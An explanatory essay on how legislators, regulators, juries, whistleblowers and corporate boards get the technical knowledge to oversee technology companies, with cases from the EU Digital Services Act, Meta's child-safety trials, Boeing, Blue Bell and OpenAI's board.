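The *Tech FUTURES Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, would write the team into law. This might make the team harder to abolish, but its support would depend on available funding. The OTA still exists in law because Congress never repealed the act that established it. In 2019 the House tried to give the office $6 million, but the final budget left the money out.

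The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment is hard to connect to any particular bad law, because members can still ask muddled questions after an excellent briefing or vote against good advice. But Congress lost advice from people who worked for it and had nothing to sell. That advice would have been useful when Mark Zuckerberg was suggesting how to regulate Facebook.

### Engineers at the regulators

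Regulators need technical staff more than legislators do, because they have to apply a law to particular products. Three of the most important regulators of online services have tried to hire such people. Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, took on online safety in 2023 and recruited partly from technology companies. The European Commission opened a research centre in Seville the same year to help its investigators study algorithms. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, set up an Office of Technology so that its lawyers could consult engineers.

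Former employees of a company know which records it keeps and what its engineers call them, so they can ask for the right document. They may also share the company's assumptions or hope to work there again.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that the agency had shrunk from about 1,300 people to about 1,200 and that he was aiming for about 1,100. Most of its staff are not technologists, and many work on mergers or ordinary fraud. Headcount is a rough guide to expertise, since ten engineers who can read a recommendation system's code may help an investigation more than 50 extra lawyers would. But a small technical team is easily overstretched when a single company employs thousands of engineers.

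### Making the company produce the knowledge

A regulator that can't match a company's knowledge can require the company to study its own risks. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares this with two more familiar approaches. A regulator worried about pollution could tell a factory which filter to install, or limit what comes out of its chimney. Under management-based regulation, the factory must look for its own hazards, write a plan to reduce them and keep records that an inspector can read.

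Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring companies to plan their own controls works best when companies differ too much for one rule to suit them all and when the regulator can't easily measure the result. Food safety is one of their examples. A fish cannery and a sausage factory have different weak points, and an inspector can't test every tin for bacteria. Each company therefore has to find the points where food could become contaminated, set limits there, and record whether it keeps to them.

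Online services meet both conditions. Ofcom is responsible for more than 100,000 of them, from Instagram to small hobby forums, and nobody can measure the distress a service will cause children before they use it. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, services must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and those that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children. Services must then act on what they find and keep a record.

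The EU's Digital Services Act has a more elaborate cycle for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Suppose a video platform's autoplay is keeping 14-year-olds awake.

1. At least once a year, the company has to look for serious risks in its service, including risks from its design and its recommendation system. Autoplay should appear on the list.
2. It chooses measures in proportion to the risk, such as turning autoplay off for children at night.
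3. An independent auditing firm, which the company pays, checks whether it has met its duties. If the auditor is not fully satisfied, it recommends changes.
4. The company has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't.
5. Within three months of receiving the audit, it publishes the assessment, its measures and the audit, without confidential details.
6. The Commission can demand the underlying records and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Approved researchers can also apply for internal data, for example on how late children watched before and after the change.

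The overseer no longer has to identify the risk from scratch. If the company's list omits autoplay, a parents' group can ask why. A researcher can ask for the figures behind any claim that the company's measure worked.

A new feature that could seriously affect these risks needs an assessment before its launch. In April 2024 TikTok released TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission asked for the risk assessment, didn't get it by the deadline and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and promised in August not to bring them back in the EU. The Commission could act because the assessment was missing, without having to prove that the rewards were addictive.

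Fining a company for a missing document is less effective when the company ignores the regulator. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to hand over its assessment of illegal content. The site refused to pay and challenged Ofcom's authority in an American court.

### Assessments written to satisfy the form

Companies may also produce an uninformative document. A platform that admits a serious risk creates evidence against itself and may have to change a profitable design, so it has good reason to write a long, careful report that describes every risk as under control. The auditor, whom the platform pays and may hire again, has little reason to be harsh. British law also weakens the incentive to look for risks that Ofcom's codes don't mention, because a service that adopts all the relevant measures in the codes counts as complying with the duties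 they cover.

The first European round gives the objection some support. The large platforms published their first assessments and audits in late 2024, and the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group reviewed them the following spring. It found that the platforms wrote much more about harmful user posts than about risks from their own design, and gave too few figures for outsiders to check whether their measures worked. The group's members campaign for strict enforcement, but anyone can check the published reports to see which figures they contain.

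Researchers' access to data, which is supposed to make up for reports that lack detail, also began badly. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same reason. The detailed rules on access to internal data took effect only in late October 2025, so researchers could not use them in the first round.

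A poor assessment can still be useful to a regulator that can read it critically. In February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed how endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications might harm users. It said the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings. The Commission could bring this case because the law required TikTok to assess these harms, but it also needed staff who knew which figures the assessment should have included.

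Some evidence from factories suggests that compulsory planning changes behaviour. Several American states required plants to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals, though most did not require them to carry the plans out. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared plants in states with and without such laws and found larger falls in toxic releases where planning was compulsory. Presumably some managers had never looked for savings until they had to write a plan.

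Platforms may respond less well than factories, because a factory that uses less solvent saves money, whereas a platform that gets children to bed earlier loses viewing time. Researchers could also measure toxic releases in pounds, even if they had to rely on the plants' own reports. Regulators of social media would need a similar measure, such as how many children use an app after midnight, to tell whether the paperwork was changing anything. Outside testers can already do part of this by checking whether a safety feature described in a company's assessment works on a real phone.

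### The same problem with AI companies

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission therefore relies on the developers it supervises to produce much of the knowledge it uses. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

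The FTC has no special AI law of this kind. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children, using its power to study an industry. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had since subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer-protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC can enforce that law by comparing what a company told customers with the company's own records, much as outside testers compared Instagram's promises with its behaviour. That takes less technical skill than judging whether a model is safe, but someone at the agency still has to know which records to ask for.

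The Commission's task is harder because it may have to decide whether a developer ran the right tests on a system that the developer itself doesn't fully understand. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but many of the best-qualified people already work for the developers, which can pay far more than a public body. The Commission may therefore have the legal right to examine a model before it has found enough experts to do so.

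## Court records, internal research and whistleblowers

Juries have no technical staff, and jurors are not chosen for knowing how an app works. But in early 2026 two American juries found against Meta after reading emails and research reports that its employees had written for one another. The juries could see these documents because a lawsuit gives outsiders a right to search a company's files.

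### How a lawsuit opens a company's files

Once someone sues in an American court, each side can demand documents that bear on the dispute, a process called discovery. The company must search its files and hand over what it finds, however damaging, though it can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. If it refuses, a judge can order it to comply and punish it for disobeying. The people suing can ask for all research on teenagers' wellbeing, for example, without knowing that a particular study exists.

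Lawyers also question witnesses under oath before the trial, as they did Kaley's mother in 2025. Lying under oath is a crime, and if a witness changes her story in court, lawyers will probably read her earlier answer back to her.

Expert witnesses then read the confidential material and explain it. Each side hires its own and cross-examines the other's. Christakis (2025) certified in *Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis* that he owed the court an "overriding duty of candor", although he was writing for the plaintiffs. Experts are also well paid. The Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study* reports that Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, charged New Mexico $1,000 an hour to testify against Meta. Hearing both sides gives some protection to jurors who can't judge the science themselves.

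### Kaley's case against Meta and YouTube

Kaley argued that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had negligently designed their apps to hook children and had worsened her mental health. Because of Section 230, her lawyers focused on features the companies had designed, such as autoplay and endless feeds, rather than users' posts. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

Lanier (2026), in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, described the evidence to a Senate subcommittee two months after the verdict. She was one of Kaley's lawyers, so she chose documents that helped her client, but she quoted many of them directly.

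| Document | What it contained | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube presentation, 2016 | A hope that the app would be "Addictive" | Whether the staff meant more than "popular", and whether they succeeded |
| Meta email, February 2020 | An admission that banning under-13s with "no way of enforcing" the ban was "just indefensible" | Whether enforcement would have helped Kaley, who was already about 14 |
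| Meta email, May 2020 | A vice-president's objection to allowing filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Whether the filters did harm. She expected no hard data on this for years |
| Meta staff chat, October 2023 | A complaint that the main algorithm maximised teenagers' sessions "as with everyone else" | How well the writers knew the algorithm |

A juror can understand any of these without training. In the 2023 chat, employees also remarked that nobody had asked Meta to build "30 tools". Outside testers made much the same criticism of Instagram's long list of safety features.

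In 2021, Meta's head of safety told Senator Blumenthal that the company didn't "do" finstas, which are secret second accounts. Lanier says internal documents showed that Meta had a team working on their growth. Blumenthal had no way of knowing which documents to request, but Kaley's lawyers could find them by reading everything.

The documents were better evidence of what the companies knew than of what had hurt Kaley. Meta estimated that over four million children under 13 were on Instagram in 2015, around the time she joined at age nine. The estimate shows that the company knew about children like her, but not how she would have felt without Instagram. The jurors had to weigh her own account, her family history and the competing experts to judge that.

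In March 2026, jurors found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing the plaintiff's harm. They awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in June to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

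### New Mexico's case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had failed to protect children from sexual abuse, solicitation and trafficking. The state also argued that Meta's public statements about safety contradicted its internal documents. Jurors can make that comparison with much less science than they would need to decide what caused one person's depression. Meta's lawyer acknowledged at the trial that predators and harmful posts sometimes get past its automated systems, but said the company removes the vast majority of harmful content.

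The jury set a penalty of $375 million, one day before the verdict in Los Angeles. Meta said it would appeal. In August a judge ordered the company to take measures to protect young users and to pay a further $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. (A $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed in October belongs to a different case, mainly about privacy.)

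The two sums come to $942 million. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion. At that rate, Meta earns $942 million in about six days and the whole of Kaley's award, whose cost it shares with Google, in less than an hour. The threat to Meta comes from the thousands of similar cases still pending.

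### What Project MYST measured

Both juries also heard about Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), a study Meta ran with the University of Chicago in the 2023–24 school year. It surveyed about 1,000 American teenagers and their parents. Lanier says the researchers followed the teenagers over time and linked their answers to records of their Instagram activity. Her exhibit is an internal report from March 2024, marked as work in progress.

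The main outcome was attentiveness, roughly how aware teenagers felt of their social media use and how able they felt to control it. The researchers compared this with what parents did, such as following a child's account, monitoring it and setting rules. ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* quotes their conclusion that "parental and household factors have little association with teens' reported levels of attentiveness". Teenagers who had been through bullying or family trouble reported less attentiveness.

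In the Instagram records, teenagers whose parents monitored their accounts spent more time on the app than other teenagers and scored higher on a measure of potentially problematic use.

Lanier told the senators that Instagram's design "overwhelms" parents' efforts "entirely". The study can't show this because it found only a correlation, and the heavy use may have come before the parents' efforts, as in earlier research on parental controls. Lembke gave the New Mexico jury much the same explanation, saying that heavy users were more likely to have parents trying to get them to stop.

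An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose that, without supervision, 50 teenagers would spend four hours a day on Instagram and another 50 would spend one hour. Parents supervise 40 of the heavy users and ten of the light ones, and supervision cuts a teenager's use by a quarter. The supervised teenagers then average 2.55 hours a day and the unsupervised ones 1.6 hours, even though supervision reduced use in every home where parents tried it.

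Because Meta followed the same teenagers over time, its researchers could have checked whether a teenager's use fell after the parents began monitoring. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* describes a Manchester study that compared children with their own usual behaviour to find out whether social media made them anxious. Lanier mentions no such comparison in MYST.

Feeling in control is also different from using an app less. A father who takes the phone away at 9pm may give his daughter more sleep without making her feel more able to put it down herself. Meta's lawyers raised another limit of the study, which asked whether teenagers felt they used social media too much and didn't diagnose addiction. Lembke told jurors that one in three of the teenagers had reported compulsive use, but a teenager can report this without having a clinical disorder.

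Other research suggests that parents can make more of a difference. According to the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, a Gallup report found no link between screen time and an index of mental health problems among teenagers who had strong self-control and a close relationship with parents who supervised them. This finding is also a correlation, and these teenagers were a minority.

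Meta never published MYST, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from testimony and from the pages that opposing lawyers selected. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that he remembered little beyond the study's name, although documents suggested that he had approved it. He confirmed that Meta had issued no warning to parents based on the findings. In Senate testimony two months before the date on the MYST report, Meta had cited families' continued use of its supervision tools. Parents who had turned on those tools would have had good reason to want to know about the study, even though it doesn't prove that the tools fail.

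### Haugen and Béjar

Employees can reveal such research much sooner than a court. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021, and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the US financial regulator. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that on 11 of the survey's 12 difficulties, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, girls who struggled with them more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The girls were judging the effect for themselves, so the survey could not establish that Instagram caused either the harm or the benefit.

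Arturo Béjar, who later tested Instagram's safety tools, took Meta's leaders the results of a survey in which his team had asked users what had happened to them in the past seven days. Of those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances. Meta's public safety reports counted how often people saw posts that broke its rules, and did not mention the survey. A message can upset a 13-year-old without breaking any rule, so the public figures could look reassuring while many children were having bad experiences.

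Béjar emailed the results to Zuckerberg in October 2021 and made them public in Senate testimony two years later. He testified at Kaley's trial that Zuckerberg never replied. Meta has answered that surveys of what users perceive and counts of rule-breaking posts measure different things. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the public saw only the counts.

Whistleblowers are the "fire alarms" of oversight theory, and Haugen's testimony led to an investigation of Instagram, which a group of state attorneys general announced within weeks. Many of them sued in 2023. According to EPIC, a privacy group, their case relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications, which they had obtained through discovery.

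### Documents that opponents chose

Anyone can now read much of this material. Haidt and Rausch (2026), who argue that social media harms the young, published a collection of Meta's internal studies in January. They also use company documents as one line of evidence in a broader case against the platforms, under a heading that Meta "knows or believes that it is harming children at an industrial scale". Readers who use the collection are therefore relying partly on the judgement of people who had already reached that conclusion.

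The documents are also less independent of outside critics than they seem. Meta's February 2020 email stated that the company knew of harms to pre-teens, "including the evidence that Jon Haidt showed us". The email partly repeated Haidt's argument, so quoting it as separate confirmation of his view would count the same evidence twice.

In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta accuses the lawyers suing it of using "cherry-picked quotes and snippets of conversations taken out of context". The same 2020 email gives this accusation some support. Meta's growth team had proposed sign-up screens whose colours would steer children towards saying they were 13, and the email's author recommended rejecting them. Lanier presents the recommendation as a concern about legal exposure, because the author warned that the designs would undermine Meta's claim to be keeping children out. But the email also shows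 employees arguing against a manipulative design.

Selection matters most for statistical studies. If a company ran 200 studies of a harmless product, about five would probably show a statistically significant harmful effect by chance. A lawyer could show a jury only those five. In court, Meta can respond with the studies left out, but a leak or an online collection includes no such response.

The selection of documents matters less for plain facts, because more favourable documents would not change them. For example, Lanier cites a Meta document stating that Instagram began collecting users' ages only in December 2019, nine years after its launch.

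Meta could also answer the charge of cherry-picking by publishing its studies in full, as Facebook did in 2021 with two of the presentations Haugen leaked. Instead, *Beyond the Headlines* cites a fall in depression among American teenagers, from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while social media use held steady or rose. This evidence is selective too, since depression could have fallen for other reasons.

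### Slow, and easy to cut short

Courts usually look at harm after it has happened. Kaley was 20 when the jury read about children who had joined Instagram when she did. An employee had called YouTube's goal "viewer addiction" in an email 14 years before the trial. A regulator with access to the same material in 2015 could have acted when Kaley was nine.

A company can also end a case before the jury has heard it. The second Los Angeles trial had reached jury selection when Meta settled the last of the claims against it, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), and Snap settled soon afterwards. A school district in rural Kentucky, the first chosen for a trial, had sought more than $60 million before all four companies settled on undisclosed terms, Fortune (2026) reports. Screenagers, a campaigning website for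 parents, argues that settlements keep internal documents private. Settlements do keep some exhibits out of court, but some material still becomes public. Lembke (2025) wrote *Expert Report of Anna Lembke* under a court order protecting confidential material, and a less redacted version was later released.

The state attorneys general got continuing access to Meta through a settlement reached in August 2026, eight days into their trial. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion. Teenagers would generally face a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and no access between midnight and 6am. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will be able to examine Meta's data, systems and staff, and will publish summaries of its findings. Most of the obligations last ten years. The settlement gives the states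 a way to find out whether the company is changing while the children concerned are still young, which neither a trial nor a leak could give them.

### Whether exposure discourages research

California law gives companies an extra reason to avoid studying harm. A jury can award punitive damages if a company consciously disregarded a danger, and half of Kaley's award was punitive. A company that never looked for the danger would be harder to punish in this way, but it could still be negligent for failing to notice what a careful company would have found.

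Meta appears to have become more guarded after Haugen's disclosures. In October 2021 it closed some internal discussion groups that had been open to most employees. In 2025 several current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had since screened, and sometimes blocked, research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that part of the business since 2022.

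But the leak did not stop Meta from studying awkward questions, since MYST began about two years later. Secrecy also predated the leak. According to a court filing that Reuters reported in 2025, Meta dropped a project in 2020 after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed.

Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to stay ignorant by making research compulsory, as the European Union's risk assessments do, or by having someone else do it. The states' settlement will also create a foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing online, according to Scientific American. But the auditor's access excludes legally privileged material, so if Meta's lawyers commission a sensitive study as part of their legal advice, the company may be able to keep it from the auditor too.

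## Studies and cases of company boards

Even without a lawsuit, Meta's directors could have seen the research that jurors read in 2026, but only if they knew it existed.

The board of a large American company typically meets fewer than a dozen times a year, and managers write most of the papers it receives. Boeing's board met on 16 and 17 December 2018, seven weeks after a new 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. The directors set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, according to *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a Delaware ruling that recounts shareholders' allegations.

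Appointing an expert might help directors who can't understand what managers tell them. It would help less if managers tell them nothing, because the directors would need another source of information.

### Bankers on the boards of banks

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 let researchers see whether expert directors keep a company out of trouble. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, examined the careers of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks. A supervisory board oversees a bank's managers but doesn't run the bank. As they explained on VoxEU, Hau and Thum gave each member one point per sign of competence, up to three for education, six for finance and five for management. One point was for having worked in banking. They then averaged each board's scores and found that banks whose boards scored lower on finance tended to lose more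 in the crisis.

About half of these banks belonged to the state. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the state-owned banks lost about three times as much on average as the private ones, and that their boards scored about a third as high for financial competence. Many directors of the state-owned banks were political appointees who had never worked in finance.

This makes the cause hard to identify. If political pressure had pushed every state-owned bank into bad investments, regardless of who sat on its board, the banks with the least competent boards would still have lost the most, because they were the state-owned ones. Comparing banks with the same kind of owner would help, but that leaves only about 15 in each group.

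After the collapse of Credit Suisse, Hau, Radach and Thum returned to the subject in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024). They say that research in many countries has confirmed the link between competent boards and better results. They found that German boards had become only slightly more competent despite new laws, and that public banks still lagged behind.

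American banks showed almost the opposite pattern. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and did slightly better than other banks before the crisis, but did much worse during it. An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), found that the link between financial expertise and poor results in the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

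One explanation is that the experts were good at serving shareholders, who don't bear all of a bank's losses. Suppose shareholders have $5 billion in a bank, and its managers propose an investment with a 90% chance of earning $2 billion and a 10% chance of losing $20 billion. On average, the investment loses $0.2 billion. But shareholders can lose only their $5 billion, and lenders or taxpayers bear the rest of the loss, so on average shareholders gain $1.3 billion. A director who understood the investment perfectly and cared only about shareholders would approve it.

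The two studies also examined different kinds of boards. Many German state-owned banks had directors with no financial background, so even a little competence might have stopped the worst mistakes. American boards probably had more expertise to begin with, and adding to it may have given directors the confidence to take more risk.

Small German banks don't fit this explanation well. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks whose boards had more financial expertise took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suspect that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

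None of these studies can show that the directors caused the results. A bank may have recruited directors who understand complicated securities because it already planned to trade them.

### Technology skills and profits

Woerner and her colleagues at MIT have studied directors' knowledge of technology. They call directors "digitally savvy" if experience and education have taught them how new technologies will affect businesses' success over the next decade. The definition doesn't require directors to notice when a technology is harming someone.

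A study published in 2019 drew on surveys, interviews and a software analysis of 40,000 directors' biographies. NACD, an association of American directors, reports that companies with at least three tech-savvy directors had profit margins 17% higher than their competitors'.

By 2024, 72% of large companies' boards met the 2019 standard, and meeting it no longer set a company apart, according to MIT Sloan. "We had to up the bar," Woerner told The Heller Report, a recruiter's blog. The team found that, of 2,788 American companies with revenues above $1 billion, 26% had boards that also understood AI and other newer technologies. Weill, Woerner and Banner report in *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance* that these companies' return on equity was 10.9 percentage points above their industry average. If that average counts every company equally, the other 74% must have averaged about 3.8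 points below it, a gap of nearly 15 points between the two groups.

That is a very large difference for a few part-time directors to make. Profitable companies may find it easier to attract well-known technologists. Another reason for caution is that the definition was changed after the old one stopped working. Researchers who try several definitions are more likely to find one that correlates with profit by chance.

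But the old advantage could have been real and still faded, partly because the average rises as more companies have savvy directors. If such directors add ten points to a company's return, a company with them will beat the average by 7.5 points when a quarter of companies have them, but by only 2.8 points when 72% do.

Return on equity is profit as a share of the shareholders' own money, so a company can raise it by borrowing. Suppose a company has $100 million in assets and earns $8 million a year before interest. If shareholders supply all the money, their return is 8%. If the company borrows half of it at 4%, it pays $2 million in interest and earns $6 million on the shareholders' $50 million, a return of 12%. Borrowing also makes the company more likely to fail in a bad year. The MIT result might therefore partly reflect risk, as might the experts' small advantage at American banks before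 the crisis.

Few directors of large American companies disclose expertise in AI. Business Chief (2026) cites research on S&P 500 companies by the Conference Board, a business research group. More than four in five of their boards (83%) officially counted AI among the company's material risks, but only 2.7% of their directors disclosed expertise in it. With about 11 directors on a board, that is roughly one such director for every three boards.

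These figures are hard to reconcile with MIT's. If a board still needs three AI-savvy directors to count as savvy, at least 7% of directors would have to understand AI for 26% of boards to qualify. The two studies covered different companies, and MIT's software may count people who don't call themselves experts. Korn Ferry cites a survey in which nearly 80% of boards had little or no experience with AI, but the firm recruits directors, so it benefits when boards worry about their lack of expertise.

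### What Blue Bell's directors heard

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to try to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to the directors of an ice cream company in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). American law doesn't require directors to be experts in their company's products.

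Blue Bell Creameries, of Texas, recalled all its products in 2015 after an outbreak of the bacterium listeria killed three people. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes and compared them with what managers had known.

| Date | What managers knew | What the board's minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | A laboratory had twice reported signs of listeria at the Oklahoma plant | No mention |
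| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and other bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and a good report from the state environmental agency |
| September 2014 | Repeated positive listeria tests, ten by the end of the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 19 February 2015 | Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | No mention |
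| 25 February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | The first discussion of the problem |

A director does not need training in microbiology to be alarmed by ten positive tests for listeria. Some of Blue Bell's directors also knew the business very well, including one who had worked there for 28 years and had been its chief financial officer.

The directors pointed out that government inspectors visited the plants and that managers received the results. Chief Justice Leo Strine replied that this showed only that managers were following routine rules, not that the board had any way of monitoring food safety. No committee was responsible for food safety, and no rule required managers to report on it. He allowed the suit to go ahead.

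The duty is fairly easy to meet, because directors only have to make a good-faith effort. Strine noted that courts had dismissed suits against boards that had a reporting system, even when it failed to catch serious harm. One of those suits, against the board of General Motors, followed the deaths of customers.

### Boeing's missing safety reports

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to tip its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed on the Indonesian flight, it pushed the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed.

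Boeing shareholders alleged that none of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. Staff could report safety concerns to an internal review group run by middle managers, but the group had no link to the board. In the summer of 2018, an engineer and senior manager at the 737 MAX factory wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane", but his warning never reached the directors.

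After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing's directors depended on Dennis Muilenburg, who was both chief executive and chairman. He first emailed them about the crash a week later. The email said the company believed the fleet was safe, but it didn't mention the MCAS software. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software, he told the board that the article was "categorically false". The US aviation regulator had estimated that the planes would have a fatal crash every two or three years unless Boeing fixed the software. In late February 2019 the directors put off an investigation of their own. Two weeks later a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board.

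An independent aerospace engineer on the board might have made a difference. When the directors approved the design in 2011, nobody asked how larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. Many of the directors had backgrounds in politics or finance. Muilenburg had spent his whole career at Boeing and gave the board a member who knew its aircraft well, but he was also the manager the other directors were supposed to supervise.

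More reports might not have helped either. Boeing's analysis had concluded that MCAS was not critical to safety, and later work assumed that pilots would react to a fault within four seconds. Those official assessments alone would have reassured the board. It also needed to hear from the engineer who asked in 2015 whether the plane was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and to have someone who could see why the question mattered.

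After the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing director Arthur Collins proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality. At Medtronic, a medical device maker, he had begun every board meeting with product quality and safety, before any discussion of money. But he wrote that he didn't think Boeing had a systemic quality problem. In April the board spent over two hours on the 737 MAX and set up a committee to study how Boeing designed and built its aircraft. More than half of the committee's 18 fact-finding sessions had only one director present.

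Judge Morgan Zurn ruled that the shareholders could pursue their claim against the directors, both for having no system for reporting on safety and for ignoring the warning of the first crash. The defendants settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports. Neither Zurn's ruling nor Strine's followed a trial, and both judges had to assume that the shareholders' factual claims were true.

### Two boards that understood technology

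Few boards have had more technical skill than Meta's. In March 2023 the Employees' Retirement System of the State of Rhode Island (2023) and other investors sued its current and former directors, who included the founders or co-founders of Netflix, Dropbox and WhatsApp. Business Report (2023) quotes their accusation that Meta's leaders had "turned a blind eye" to human trafficking and child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Meta said the suit misrepresented its efforts to combat both.

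Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the claims of harm to the company were speculative and that the investors should first have asked the board to act (Fortune, 2024). The investors pointed to falls in the share price and huge legal costs. The Delaware court later paused the suit while cases in California and Texas continued, according to Law360's *Chancery Pauses Meta Suit While Calif., Texas Cases Continue*, so the accusation has not yet gone to trial.

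Even if the investors win, the damages will go to Meta, and in cases like this they often come from the directors' insurers (Insurance Journal, 2023). The suit concerns the company's losses, not what happened to the children. In a separate case, a federal judge dismissed a claim that Meta had misled shareholders about its ability to keep children safe, partly because the plaintiff hadn't shown that shareholders lost money (Reuters, *Meta Platforms defeats shareholder lawsuit over child safety claims*, 2024). Directors therefore have a weaker legal reason to look for harms that cost the company nothing.

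An investor suit over Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data, was the first claim under Delaware's oversight duty to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The investors originally sought at least $7 billion but settled after one day of testimony for $190 million, which insurers will pay (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026)). The settlement terms, in Meta's *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025), begin with a programme that lets employees report suspected violations anonymously and forbids retaliation. Boeing's staff could report problems too, so the programme's value depends largely on whether reports reach the directors. Meta's directors also have limited power to act on reports, because Mark Zuckerberg, the controlling shareholder, could replace any who opposed him.

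Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She presumably meant the outside directors, since the board also included the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist. She also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it almost impossible for the board to know how well they were working.

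OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He and another director, Larry Summers, wrote in The Economist that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Managers may have thought the launch too minor to mention to the board. If so, they were deciding what the board needed to know, and they misjudged the most important product the company had released.

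In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board had formal authority over him, but his staff's support gave him much of the real authority. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after the dismissal, said that a law firm's review had found it was not about product safety. OpenAI has since set up an anonymous hotline for employees.

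### An expert or a channel

These cases suggest that an independent channel of information helps a board more than an expert does. Blue Bell's directors could have understood the test results, and Boeing's could have understood the factory manager's warning. The boards of Meta and OpenAI had plenty of technical knowledge, but according to Toner, OpenAI's outside directors still did not know about a major launch.

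Some statistical evidence supports this too. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks, found that banks whose boards adopted "risk appetite" practices performed better and were less exposed to rare, very large losses. These practices involve deciding in advance how much risk to accept and checking the bank against that limit. The banks adopted them after regulators intervened, so the results may not come only from well-run banks choosing to adopt them, though well-run banks may still have complied sooner or more fully.

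The court cases probably make reporting channels look more important than they are. Delaware law penalises boards for failing to set up a reporting system, not for lacking experts, so shareholders' lawyers look for missing reports. Boards whose reporting systems prevented a disaster seldom end up in court, and the General Motors case shows that people can die even when a system exists. The studies of experts measure profits, losses and risk to the company, so they can't show whether an expert director would protect a child using the company's app.

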